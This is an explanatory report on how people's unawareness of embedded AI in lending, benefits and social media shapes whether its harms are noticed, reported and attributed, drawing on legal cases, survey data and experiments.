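# How unnoticed everyday AI use affects whether its harms get detected

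## What has to happen before a harm from AI is detected?

Embedded AI is artificial intelligence that works inside a product, service or decision process without being presented to the person as AI. Credit scores, job application filters and programs that flag benefit claims for fraud can all be embedded AI. Unnoticed use means using embedded AI, or being subject to its output, without knowing that AI is involved. When such a system does harm, someone has to notice the harm, tell someone else and connect it to the system before anyone can fix the fault. Not knowing about the AI could hinder each of these steps. Researchers have seldom measured how much it does, and the effect seems to depend heavily on the kind of harm.

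### One refused loan

In July 2015, a man in his thirties living in a thinly populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, reports that he asked the company for its reasons. The company first said it did not have to give any, then said that a scoring service had rated him by statistical methods. He took the matter to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, whose office spent more than a year on it.

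The man had no record of missed payments, and Svea Ekonomi had not looked at his income. The investigation showed that the formula instead relied on population statistics, giving points according to how common bad credit records were among people of the same sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. More than two and a half years after the refusal, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal banned the practice and set a fine of 100,000 euros to be imposed if the company continued it. The decision is dated 21 March 2018, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a Finnish regulator's notice that the European Data Protection Board republished.

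The same formula presumably turned down other people. In a statement published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the ombudsman called this the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending and said that, as far as the office knew, other creditors scored applicants in a similar way. Seven years later, the country's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, reviewed lenders' procedures. Its *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026) reports that some lenders had not checked their scoring criteria against discrimination law.

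Svea Ekonomi was the deployer, the organisation that uses a system in its decisions, as distinct from the developer that built it. The man was the affected person, a term for anyone affected by a system's output, whether or not they operate the system. Detection happens when someone able to act on a harm, or on a pattern of harms, learns that it exists. In this case, that happened with the ombudsman's inquiry. Until then, the man knew only that he had no loan. Reporting means telling a company, a regulator or a journalist about the harm, or submitting it to a database.

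Attribution means linking a harm to the AI system that contributed to it. Misattribution means blaming something else for a harm that AI caused, or blaming AI for a harm it did not cause. Under-reporting is the gap between the harms that occur and those that reach a given record, so its size depends on the record. For example, a thousand people who were refused loans could all complain to their bank, and a list of AI failures might still include none of their cases.

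It is debatable whether a points formula based on population statistics counts as AI. The applicant would have been in the same position with a more elaborate model, but the classification can determine which records the case is eligible for.

### Knowing that AI is common and knowing that it acted here

The Finnish applicant may well have known that lenders use computers to judge people. But he learned that a score had counted against him only by pressing the company, and what went into the score came out only after the ombudsman's office had worked on the case. Following the news teaches people that lenders use such systems, but not how a lender decided their own application. A survey can therefore show that nearly everybody has heard of AI in lending without showing how many people could tell that a model produced a particular refusal.

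*A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on how to document and assess algorithmic systems, points out that a job applicant denied an interview by an algorithm would not necessarily know that an algorithm had made the choice. To win in court, the applicant would also have to show that they lost the opportunity because of a flawed product.

A notice tells a person that AI plays a part in a service or in a decision about them. This can help them detect a harm, but they may still be unable to say what the system did. In 2019 Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman, a different office from the one that handled the discrimination case, examined what Svea Ekonomi told applicants about its automated decisions. The EDPB reported that the information did not explain the logic well enough for applicants to understand the grounds for a decision, and that the ombudsman ordered the company to change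 it.

Someone who knows only that AI is common can still guess that it was involved in their own case. Such guesses lead people to attribute some harms correctly, but a person who expects an algorithm behind every refusal will sometimes blame one for a clerk's mistake.

### Naming, blaming, claiming

Sociologists of law have terms for the early part of this path. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) asked why so few injuries turn into disputes, and divided the path into three steps: naming, blaming and claiming. *Naming, blaming, claiming*, an interview with the three of them forty years later, ranks the article among the most influential in socio-legal studies.

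Naming happens when a person says to himself that an experience has injured him. The article gives the hypothetical example of people who live downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom have cancer and do not know it. Another example is shipyard workers who took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them with trouble breathing. Asbestosis became a disease that one could claim for only when they stopped taking this for granted. Blaming follows when the person holds somebody else at fault and believes that something could be done about it. Claiming is telling the party at fault and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses, or stalls for long enough, there is a dispute.

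According to Felstiner and colleagues, most injuries are lost early, before anyone makes a claim. They suspected that naming, or recognizing that one has been injured, mattered more than any later decision. They drew on a few consumer and legal-needs studies and offered the scheme as a framework for research, so it identifies the stages where injuries may be lost but not how many are lost at each.

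Under the scheme, an injured person doesn't need to understand the mechanism that caused the harm. The shipyard worker blames his employer or the manufacturer of the insulation, and the refused borrower can blame the lender. When a harm is as plain as a refusal, then, unnoticed AI use doesn't affect naming, and the borrower still has someone to claim against. It is most likely to affect blame. People who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, or to complain if they do, and a borrower who thinks a refusal was a fair judgment of his finances is in that position. If he had known that the lender never looked at his finances, he might have protested. But knowing that a computer made the decision could also discourage him from protesting, if he thought it more objective than a clerk.

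All of this is hard to measure, for a reason given in the article. To count workers who are sick without knowing it, a researcher has to ask about symptoms, and the questions change what the workers perceive. A survey that asks people whether an algorithm has ever wronged them has the same problem. For some injuries, the article suggests checking documents instead, such as reading loan contracts to find house buyers whose terms are unfair. The equivalent for embedded AI would be reading the deployer's own records of decisions.

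*Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023) traces how harms from automated decisions on public benefits became legal claims. Before litigation, claimants had no explanation of the decision, did not understand it and had no success in hearings, which made it hard to tell whether the decision was wrong. The dissertation draws on interviews and court records, including opinions and expert reports, so it is better evidence of how some people reached litigation than of how many gave up.

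### Six filters between a harm and a database

A claim against a lender is one sort of record. An entry in a public database of AI failures is another, and the path to it is longer. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe it as a funnel with six filters in sequence:

- Detection: the harm occurs, and it is possible to detect it. (This is a weaker condition than detection in the sense above, which requires that someone able to act actually knows.)
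- Attribution: somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure.
- Recording: somebody makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
- Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The second filter, attributing the harm to AI, is an addition to the steps of naming, blaming and claiming. A borrower can name the injury, blame the bank, claim against it and win without anyone mentioning AI, and the case will still fail at attribution. This early omission also affects the later filters. A reporter who reads a complaint file that does not mention AI has no reason to write about AI. A contributor who searches the news for AI failures will then miss the article, and the case will not meet a definition that requires an AI system.

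Someone other than the affected person can make the attribution. In Finland, the company revealed that it had used a score after the man had complained, so the filters do not always apply in the stated order.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 405* concerns Schufa, Germany's most influential credit agency. One of the two articles behind the entry opens with a man whose bank refused to raise his credit-card limit before a holiday because of his Schufa rating. That refusal alone would probably not have been recorded as an incident. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* describes how a crowdfunded campaign collected more than 3,000 people's credit reports and data journalists analysed about 2,000 of them. The sample was not representative, but it was large enough for the journalists to find, as Columbia Journalism Review recounts, that the scores favoured older people, women and people who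 seldom moved house.

The entry also shows that a credit score can pass the scope filter in at least one database. Definitions of an AI incident vary, but it is roughly an event in which an AI system is implicated in actual or alleged harm. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. It lists harms that are only plausible separately, as hazards.

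Mengesha and colleagues expect few cases like Schufa's to get through the filters. Their example of a harm unlikely to be included is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No claimant has the money to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone has named the pattern. The researchers think a chatbot that produces something shocking in the United States has a far better chance of inclusion. These are their judgements, and they give no pass rates for the filters.

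### A worked example with invented figures

One would need pass rates to say how much ignorance of AI matters. All figures in the following example are invented to show how the steps combine.

Suppose a lender's model harms 10,000 people. Half of them notice, and 5% of those complain, which gives 250 complaints. One in five complainants suspects AI, and half of their complaints are recorded as AI-related, which leaves 25 records. If the lender sent everyone a notice that raised suspicion of AI from 20% to 80% and changed nothing else, there would be 100 records.

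| Stage | No notice | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People who notice the harm (50%) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Complaints (5% of those) | 250 | 250 |
| Complainants who suspect AI (20% or 80%) | 50 | 200 |
| Complaints on file as AI-related (half of those) | 25 | 100 |
| Harms before the tenth AI-related record | about 4,000 | about 1,000 |

If an investigator needs ten records to see a pattern, the pattern appears after about 4,000 harms without the notice and about 1,000 with it. Without the notice, the model therefore harms about 3,000 more people before the investigator can see the pattern. These figures are averages, and chance alone would typically move either count up or down by about a third.

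The number of complaints stays at 250 throughout. An investigator who read every complaint against this lender, whatever cause it gave, would have seen ten about these harms after only 400 had occurred, with or without a notice. So the delay affects people who look only for complaints that blame AI. A regulator that watches for any unusual cluster of complaints could be quicker, but ten might not stand out from all the others the lender receives. Attributing the harms to AI helps there, because it gives scattered complaints something in common.

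Because the steps multiply, raising the share of people who complain from 5% to 20% would produce 100 AI-related records, the same number as the notice does. It would also raise the number of complaints from 250 to 1,000. The share who notice and the share of suspicions that end up on file are already 50%, so raising either to 100% would only double the records, to 50. The example leaves out misattribution. A notice would presumably also raise suspicion among customers whom the model had not harmed, and some of their complaints would end up in the same file.

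### Harms that show only by comparison

The example assumes that half of the affected people notice. That share could be too low for a refused loan, a stopped benefit or a wrongful arrest, because the person can see the loss without knowing anything about anyone else. Other harms show only when someone compares one person's treatment with another's. A customer who gets a credit limit of 2,000 euros has no reason to feel wronged until she hears that someone in the same position got 10,000. In the Finnish case, the man could see that he had been refused a loan, which was enough to make him start asking questions, but he could not see that a woman would have got it.

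An explanation does not solve this problem. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) begins with a loan applicant whose lender gives a short credit history and too much debt as its reasons. She knows the reasons but still cannot compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. When cases like this succeed, someone has usually looked at many decisions together. In 2023, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law settled with the company iTutorGroup for $365,000 after using results across applicants to show that the company's hiring software filtered out people over 55.

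Of the 168 legal cases that Stewart collected, opacity (not knowing why a decision came out as it did) was the main obstacle in only 7%, compared with 74% for lack of access to evidence. The 7% figure may understate how often ignorance matters because, as Stewart warns, people who never learn why a decision went against them may never reach a court.

Hakkarainen (2021) argues in *Naming something collective does not make it so* that algorithmic discrimination is collective by nature. Scoring systems sort people into groups that the law does not always recognise, and they make it harder for people to see the reasons for their results. Someone who scores poorly because of an unusual mixture of age, address and language may not know whom to compare themselves with.

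Comparisons sometimes happen by luck. The best-known example involves the Apple Card, a credit card underwritten by the bank Goldman Sachs. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination and an algorithm that customer service could not explain. A co-founder of Apple reported something similar. The state's regulator, the New York State Department of Financial Services, then analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, which explained the gap. The bank's model had treated the spouses differently but, on this evidence, not because of their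 sex. Comparing two people was enough to raise a suspicion of discrimination, but the regulator needed the large data set to test it.

Almost all the complainants were surprised because lenders had treated them well before, which made them an unusual group. Similarly, Gules-Guctas noticed that benefit claimants took the automated decision for an anomaly because it contradicted their earlier experience. People can therefore compare a decision with their own past, but this helps only if they were treated better before. People whom lenders have always refused may not be surprised by a model that is unfair to them.

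Hearing about other people's cases can help people recognise that they have been harmed too. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme in which a woman told how she had won damages from the police over a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women who recognised their own experience in hers telephoned the station with similar stories. Borrowers who do not know that a model scored them are less likely to recognise themselves in a report about that model, so unnoticed use can reduce the total number of complaints as well as the number that mention AI.

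Suppose that only 5% of the 10,000 affected people in the invented example notice the harm, and the other rates stay the same. There are now 25 complaints and two or three AI-related records, so the tenth such record arrives after about 40,000 harms. Next, suppose that a notice disclosing the use of AI raises suspicion to 80%, as before, and also prompts enough people to compare results that 10% notice the harm. Complaints double to 50, AI-related records rise to 20, and the tenth arrives after about 5,000 harms. This time the notice also helps an investigator who reads every complaint regardless of its supposed cause, because the tenth complaint arrives after 2,000 harms instead of 4,000. The doubling in the share of people who notice is the most doubtful of these assumptions, because a notice that says only that AI was involved doesn't give people anyone else's results to compare with their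 own.

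## How often do people not know that AI is involved?

In the invented example of the lender, one complainant in five suspected that AI was involved. Finding a real figure would require surveying people whom a model had harmed, but pollsters have no list of them, so they survey the general public instead. Depending on the survey, they ask whether people have heard of AI, whether they can pick it out of a list of products, or whether they think they have come across it. The share who do not know runs from 3% to 82%, depending on the question.

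### How Gallup arrived at 64%

The claim that almost two-thirds of Americans use AI without realising it comes from the polling company Gallup and the non-profit Telescope. According to Gallup (2025), 3,975 US adults from a panel it recruits by random sampling filled in a web questionnaire between 26 November and 4 December 2024. The margin of error was 2.6 percentage points.

Gallup put two separate questions to them, as Jones (2025), in *Most people don’t know they’re using AI in their everyday apps*, explains. One was whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, and 36% said they had. The other was which products they had used, and 99% had used at least one of six kinds. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) lists these as navigation apps, virtual assistants, weather apps, streaming services, shopping websites and social media.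 Gallup counts all six as containing AI, so it treated everyone outside the 36% as unaware, which gives 64%. (About one point of that would be people who had used none of the six and were right not to say yes.)

Tech Brew (2025) wrote that 64% had reported using products with AI in them, but 64% is the share who had not. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* correctly gives the share who had as 36%, but loosely describes them as realising that "these products use AI". Someone who had used ChatGPT that week could truthfully report using a product with AI without knowing that a weather app uses it, so the share who are unaware of AI in any one product could be higher than 64%. It could also be lower, since Jones reports that most people recognised virtual assistants such as Siri as AI, while fewer recognised weather apps, maps and streaming services.

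Part of the 64% may reflect disagreement about what counts as AI. Gallup's Ellyn Maese told Axios that people were confused about what is "just a computer program" and what is truly AI. Tech Brew gives the survey's definition as computer systems that can do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Someone could reasonably accept that definition and still not count a weather forecast, while knowing that software produced it. A driver whose navigation app sends her down a closed road can blame the app whether or not she calls it AI. The Finnish loan applicant, however, did not know at first that a score had counted against him. Gallup's figure doesn't separate people who don't know that software is involved from people who know but don't call it AI, and a harm seems much more likely to stay hidden from the first group.

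The wording of the question also matters a great deal. In August 2024, three months before Gallup's survey, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked adults for their impression of how often they interact with AI. The trend tables in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) show that 57% said at least several times a week. Brookings reports that only 33% had ever used a chatbot, so at least 24% of adults must have had some other kind of AI in mind. Pew and Gallup both used random samples of the same population, but Pew got 57% and Gallup got 36%. Three months of extra publicity for AI should have pushed Gallup's number up, so the gap probably comes from the questions. Neither number is a reliable count of how many people are in contact with AI.

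### Picking AI out of a list

A quiz avoids some of this because it has right answers. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* describes one that 11,004 US adults took in December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT. Each of its six questions had four answers, only one of which relied on AI, plus a "not sure" option. In the question about wearable devices, for example, the right answer was a fitness tracker and the wrong ones were a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter.

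On that question, 68% of people answered correctly. The share was 65% for customer service chatbots, 64% for product recommendations, 62% for cameras that recognise faces and 57% for music playlists. The hardest item was an email service that sorts out spam, at 51%. Three in ten people got all six right, and 31% got two or fewer.

Guessing inflates the scores on single questions. If everyone who did not know the answer about spam had picked one of the four options at random, a quarter of them would have been right by luck. The share who knew, *k*, would then satisfy *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.51, which makes *k* about 35%. Plenty of people will have chosen "not sure" instead of guessing, so by this estimate the true share is between 35% and 51%. The same correction gives a minimum of 57% for the fitness tracker question, down from 68%. Luck hardly affects the three in ten with perfect scores,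 since a pure guesser would get all six right about once in 4,000 attempts. But someone who knows nothing about fitness trackers could still choose one over a thermometer because it sounds more like a computer. The quiz also told people that there was AI to find, which a bank or an email service may not do.

Outside the United States, the widest evidence comes from a study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked respondents whether they had used social media, facial recognition and virtual assistants, and whether each technology uses AI. On average, 36% did not know that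 these technologies use AI. Social media was the most widely used, by 90% of the sample, and 47% did not know it uses AI, the highest share for any of the three.

In the countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, 44% of people did not know that social media platforms use AI in the first survey, and 46% did not know in the second. Awareness did not rise even though ChatGPT was released between the surveys and AI was constantly in the news. The researchers suggest that people who don't know how algorithms shape a feed may not question what it shows them, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

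All three technologies use AI, so a respondent who says yes to everything gets every answer right. This weakens one of the study's more surprising results, that people in emerging economies were better informed than people in advanced ones (70% aware against 61%). People in emerging economies were also more likely to use the three technologies (88% against 74%), so they may have learned more from experience. Or they may have been more willing to say that a modern technology contains AI. Including a technology without AI, such as a pocket calculator, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

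### Nearly everyone has heard of AI

Whether people have heard of AI at all is now close to a settled matter. Gottfried and colleagues report that 96% of the 5,119 US adults whom Pew surveyed in February 2026 had heard or read at least a little about it. Only 3% had heard nothing, against 15% in December 2022, and the share who had heard a lot rose from 26% to 48%. (Until 2026 the question included a short definition of AI, which Pew then dropped. The 2025 result, with the definition, was 95%, so the change can't have mattered much.)

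The United Kingdom looks much the same. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) reports that 97% of respondents aged 16 and over were aware of AI, based on usable answers from 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026.

People most often associate AI with chatbots. When Pew asked for the first time, in an open-ended question, which type of AI first comes to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, 7% images and videos, 2% virtual assistants and 2% social media. None of Pew's categories covers lending, insurance or welfare, so anyone who thought of a credit score is in the 16% marked "other". Many who said "ChatGPT" could have named other uses if asked. But nobody asks a person who has just received a refusal letter, and she may consider only what comes to mind first.

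People's ratings of their own knowledge are not much better evidence of how often they don't know AI is involved. In March 2026, 45% of US adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier. The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether they agree with the statement "I know which types of products and services use artificial intelligence", and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reprints the results. Agreement measures confidence, which can be misplaced. In the Melbourne study, 48% reported that they knew little about AI, including when it is being used, yet 60% thought they could use it effectively.

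### Loans and benefits

Awareness is much lower for AI systems that make decisions about people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* reports on a survey that this British research institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. The 3,513 respondents, UK residents from a randomly recruited panel, read a definition of AI and then said whether they had heard of each of eight uses.

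Most respondents had heard of driverless cars (93%), facial recognition in policing (90%) and large language models such as ChatGPT (61%). Far fewer had heard of AI that assesses how likely someone is to repay a loan (24%) or whether they are eligible for welfare benefits (18%). Yet hardly anyone in Britain had been in a driverless car in 2024, while banks had been scoring borrowers for decades. Awareness seems to reflect news coverage more than personal experience.

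The institutes asked about personal experience only for language models and mental health chatbots. They left the question out for the other six uses, such as loan decisions, because people "would probably find it difficult to say" whether they had experienced them. The survey therefore doesn't measure how often people encounter those six uses without knowing it.

For its *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports had NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, survey 4,073 adults between 12 September and 16 October 2025. At the start, 38% thought that financial companies had been using AI for a long time, 34% thought they had only just begun, and 24% were unsure. Consumer Reports then told all respondents that these companies were already using AI and asked in which areas. Later it asked where, as far as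 they knew, they had personally encountered it.

| Use of AI | Believe that financial companies use AI for this | Say they have encountered it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service chatbots | 71% | 46% |
| Fraud detection (fraud alerts, in the second question) | 58% | 22% |
| Personalised shopping and product offers | 54% | 24% |
| Credit and loan decisions | 52% | 16% |
| Personalised pricing | 43% | 11% |
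| Investment advice | 38% | 7% |

About half of Americans believed that AI helps to decide credit applications, and about one in six (16%) said that this had happened to them. Many adults will not have applied for credit recently, and some lenders may not use anything that counts as AI, so the 36-point difference doesn't measure how many people a model had judged without their knowledge. If half of all adults had been through an AI credit decision, the 16% would mean that about a third of them had noticed. If nine in ten had, fewer than a fifth would have noticed, and if only 16% had, all of them would have. Consumer Reports thinks it likely that AI has been more involved in people's finances than they realize, which is surely right, but only lenders' records could show by how much.

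Some of the 16% may also be mistaken. An instant refusal from a website feels like AI, even if the lender only checked whether the applicant's income was above a fixed amount. Respondents had also just learned that financial companies use AI, which would make them more likely to think they had encountered it themselves.

Across the table, people notice AI more when they talk to it than when it sets a price, which they see only as a number. Only 11% said they had encountered personalised pricing. The figure for investment advice is even lower, but probably because fewer people seek it.

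### Harms that people say they have met

Survey results on AI harms depend heavily on which harms the pollster lists. The Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes asked about four online harms that "may have been AI-generated". Of those surveyed, 61% said they had encountered false information, 58% financial fraud, 58% deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos), and 39% content promoting violence, abuse or hate. Overall, 67% had encountered at least one of these harms at least a few times. Because all four are kinds of online content, someone whose benefits had stopped because of a faulty model had no way to report that in the survey. The figures therefore cannot be used to judge whether deepfakes are a more common harm than wrong decisions.

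For each of the four, at least 20% of people were unsure whether AI had produced what they saw. The others may have been wrong too. Some may have attributed a person's work to AI, since fraud and false information are much older than generative AI and victims usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote a message. People also miss AI content, since nobody reports a deepfake that fooled them completely. Among people aged 18 to 24, 85% said they had come across deepfakes, compared with 58% of the public as a whole. Young people may see more deepfakes or be better at spotting them, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

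*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 43% of people globally had experienced or witnessed negative outcomes from AI. It covered a broad range of outcomes, including inaccurate outcomes, loss of privacy and job loss. Because the figure includes outcomes that people only witnessed, it counts many that happened to someone else. In the Consumer Reports survey, 34% of those who said they had encountered an automated credit decision felt negative about it and 37% felt positive. Those who felt negative make up about 5% of all adults, but they don't include people who were turned down and never suspected that a model was involved.

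Few surveys record whether people have been unsure if they were dealing with AI or a human. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people find out whether they are talking to a machine, recruited 503 people to match the UK population, and 301 of them (60%) recalled being unsure. This figure leaves out anyone who took a bot for a person and never wondered, and it includes people who suspected a human of being a bot.

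### Most people want to be told

Surveys show strong demand for disclosure. In the Consumer Reports survey, 74% strongly agreed that they wanted companies to tell them if AI was involved in their financial services, and another 18% somewhat agreed. Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) found that 85% of respondents in New Zealand agreed that companies should disclose the use of AI in products and services. People are likely to agree with such statements because being told requires nothing of them, and a survey can't show whether they would read the notice.

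Consumer Reports also asked Americans to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan, and to choose what the explanation should contain. A list of all the factors and how much each had mattered was wanted by 63% if AI had made the decision and 61% if people had. The other answers barely differed either. It seems that Americans would like to know that AI was involved, but that they want the reasons for a refusal whether AI or people made the decision. Similarly, 61% in the British survey said that information about how AI systems had reached decisions about them would make them more comfortable with AI, and 65% said the same of a procedure for appeals.

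### Who knows least, and are they the most exposed?

Awareness of AI varies most by education and income. In Pew's 2022 quiz, 53% of Americans with a postgraduate degree got all six questions right, compared with 14% of those who had not gone beyond high school. The gap between upper and lower incomes was almost as large, at 52% to 15%. Men did better than women, at 38% to 23%, but women chose "not sure" more often, so some of that gap may reflect men's greater willingness to guess. Older people also report knowing less about AI. In the DSIT survey, 84% of those aged 16 to 19 said they knew a lot or a fair amount about it, compared with 19% of those aged 75 to 84 and 9% of those aged 85 or over.

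The people who know least about AI in consumer products often use those products least. Only 6% of Americans who went online about once a day or less got a perfect score in Pew's quiz, compared with 38% of those who were online almost constantly. In the UK, fewer than half of people aged 85 or over had used the internet in the previous three months. Someone in that age group who says she rarely deals with AI may well be right, at least about the products she uses. In Pew's 2026 survey, 34% of adults said they interacted with AI less than several times a week, and it would be a mistake to count all of them as unaware.

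Decisions about people can rely on a model's score even if those people never go online. Means-tested benefits go to people with little money, the group that did worst in Pew's quiz. Something similar may hold for credit. Consumer Reports found that 27% of people in households with incomes under $30,000 named greater access to credit as one of the improvements they most wanted in financial services, compared with 10% of those in households with $100,000 or more, which suggests that poorer people are refused credit more often. Black (46%) and Hispanic (47%) respondents were also less likely than white (54%) and English-speaking Asian (59%) respondents to believe that financial companies use AI to decide credit applications.

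The people most exposed to automated decisions about benefits and credit are therefore likely to be among the least aware of them, but none of these surveys measured exposure, so they can't confirm it. The 18% who had heard of AI in welfare assessment are a share of the whole British public. Claimants may be better informed, because they talk to one another and to advisers and have more reason to pay attention.

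Surveys also have trouble reaching the people who are probably least aware of AI. Gallup conducted its survey entirely on the web, and 94% of the British respondents answered online. The Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes recruited people who rarely or never use the internet and interviewed 222 people by telephone, but they still think their sample has too few people with poor digital skills. National awareness figures are therefore probably somewhat too high.

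## Does not knowing change what people report and whom they blame?

Many people can't tell when AI is involved. This affects whether harms get detected only if these people report fewer harms than people who can tell, or blame the harms on the wrong thing.

Suppose that one system harms two people in the same way and that only one of them knows about the AI. The claim that ignorance hinders detection is then a claim about two differences in probability (P):

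- Reporting: P(reports | knows) − P(reports | does not know)
- Attribution: P(names AI | reports and knows) − P(names AI | reports and does not know)

People who know about the AI are almost certain to name it as the cause more often than people who don't, who can name it only by guessing. Knowing could make people report harm more often, less often or equally often, and this effect is much harder to measure.

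Comparing people who know about the AI with people who don't would give a misleading answer, because more educated people are more aware of AI and also complain more, as *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) found for fraud victims. Suppose a model harms equal numbers of postgraduates and people who stopped at high school, and that 53% of the postgraduates and 14% of the others know about the AI, the same as the shares of each group with perfect scores in Pew's quiz. Suppose also that 8% of the postgraduates and 4% of the others complain, whether or not they know. Then 7.2% of the people who know will complain, against 5.4% of those who don't, and awareness would wrongly seem to raise complaints by a third.

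In a sound test, researchers would tell a random half of the people harmed by a real system about the AI, then compare the number of complaints from each half. Such tests are rare, if any exist. Researchers have instead observed a few people finding out about an algorithm and run many experiments with hypothetical decisions.

### Facebook users who blamed their friends

*I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to direct evidence. The researchers interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to resemble the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and income. Facebook's algorithm left many friends' posts out of the news feed, but 25 of the 40 (62.5%) believed that every post appeared there. Before revealing the filtering, the researchers asked why a user might miss a post. Those 25 attributed missed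 posts to their own habits, saying they scrolled too fast or visited too seldom.

The researchers then showed each user all of their friends' recent posts next to the ones that had appeared in their feed. Eleven of the 25 discovered they had misjudged people. Seven had assumed the missing friends didn't post. A few thought a friend had left Facebook, and some had concluded that a friend was hiding posts from them because the two weren't close.

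None of these beliefs would have led anyone to complain to Facebook. When participants saw the missing posts, 19 of them, including some who had already known about the algorithm, were dissatisfied or angry. Learning about the algorithm had led them to blame Facebook instead.

It is less clear that knowing would have changed what they reported. The researchers wrote to the participants two to six months later, and 30 replied. Of these, 83% had changed how they used the site, for example by sorting posts by date, and one had stopped using it. Twenty-four of the 30 were at least as satisfied with their feed as before. The researchers did not ask about complaints, but most people seem to have dealt with the problem on their own, which leaves no report for an investigator to find.

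The study had only 40 participants and no control group, so it can't reliably measure the size of any of these effects. A missing post is also a mild harm, and a session of one to three hours with a researcher teaches people far more than a line of small print would. But the study did record whom people blamed before they knew, which experiments with imaginary decisions cannot do.

### When people know that AI made the decision

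Most experiments tell some participants that AI made a decision and tell the others that a human did. Nobody is left in the dark, so strictly speaking these experiments do not test ignorance. They may come close, though. The Rotterdam School of Management, summarising research on how companies' decisions affect customers, reports that customers who hear nothing about who decided assume that it was a human. Participants who read about a human decision-maker therefore believe roughly what an unaware person believes. (That research appeared in 2022, and people may have become readier to suspect a machine since then.)

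The largest of these experiments suggests that people are slightly more willing to take legal action over a decision when they know AI made it. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a report from the research organisation RAND, gave 5,000 Americans two stories. In one, an employer turned down a well-qualified job applicant. In the other, an office refused unemployment benefits to someone entitled to them and wrongly flagged the claim as possible fraud. In half of the versions an AI algorithm made the decision, and in the other half human staff did, with otherwise identical wording. Respondents judged the algorithm more harshly, mainly because they thought it more error-prone and less transparent. They were also slightly more likely to say they would take legal action over its decisions.

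Chao and Choi (2026) found the opposite. In six experiments with more than 2,500 people, participants imagined a dispute at work, such as a colleague taking credit for their work when a bonus was at stake. When the decision went against them, they thought it was fairer and were more willing to accept it if it came from AI rather than a human manager. Chao and Choi describe them as "far less inclined to question or appeal it". The participants saw AI as unemotional and therefore impartial. When the researchers reminded them that AI often copies human biases, they reacted the same way to AI and to a human manager.

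The two results may be compatible. In the benefits story the decision was plainly wrong, so an unemotional decision-maker had no advantage, and people readily blame a machine that makes mistakes. In a workplace dispute the right answer is unclear and people suspect a manager of favouritism, so replacing the manager with a machine removes a reason to protest. The RAND respondents also judged what had happened to a stranger, while Chao and Choi's participants imagined losing something themselves. Participants in both studies were predicting or imagining their reactions, and people who say they would sue usually don't go on to do it.

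If Chao and Choi's result holds outside the laboratory, not knowing that AI was used could raise the number of complaints. An employee who thinks her manager turned her down would be more likely to appeal than one who knows a model did. But she would blame the manager in her appeal, so the employer would have more complaints overall but fewer about the model.

Consumer research suggests the effect on complaints is small in both directions. The eleven studies in *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), which the Rotterdam school summarised, show that customers react less warmly when an algorithm accepts them than when a human does, but the difference is smaller when they are refused. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that refused customers blame the decision-maker for not getting what they wanted. They apparently do this whether the decision-maker is a person or a program.

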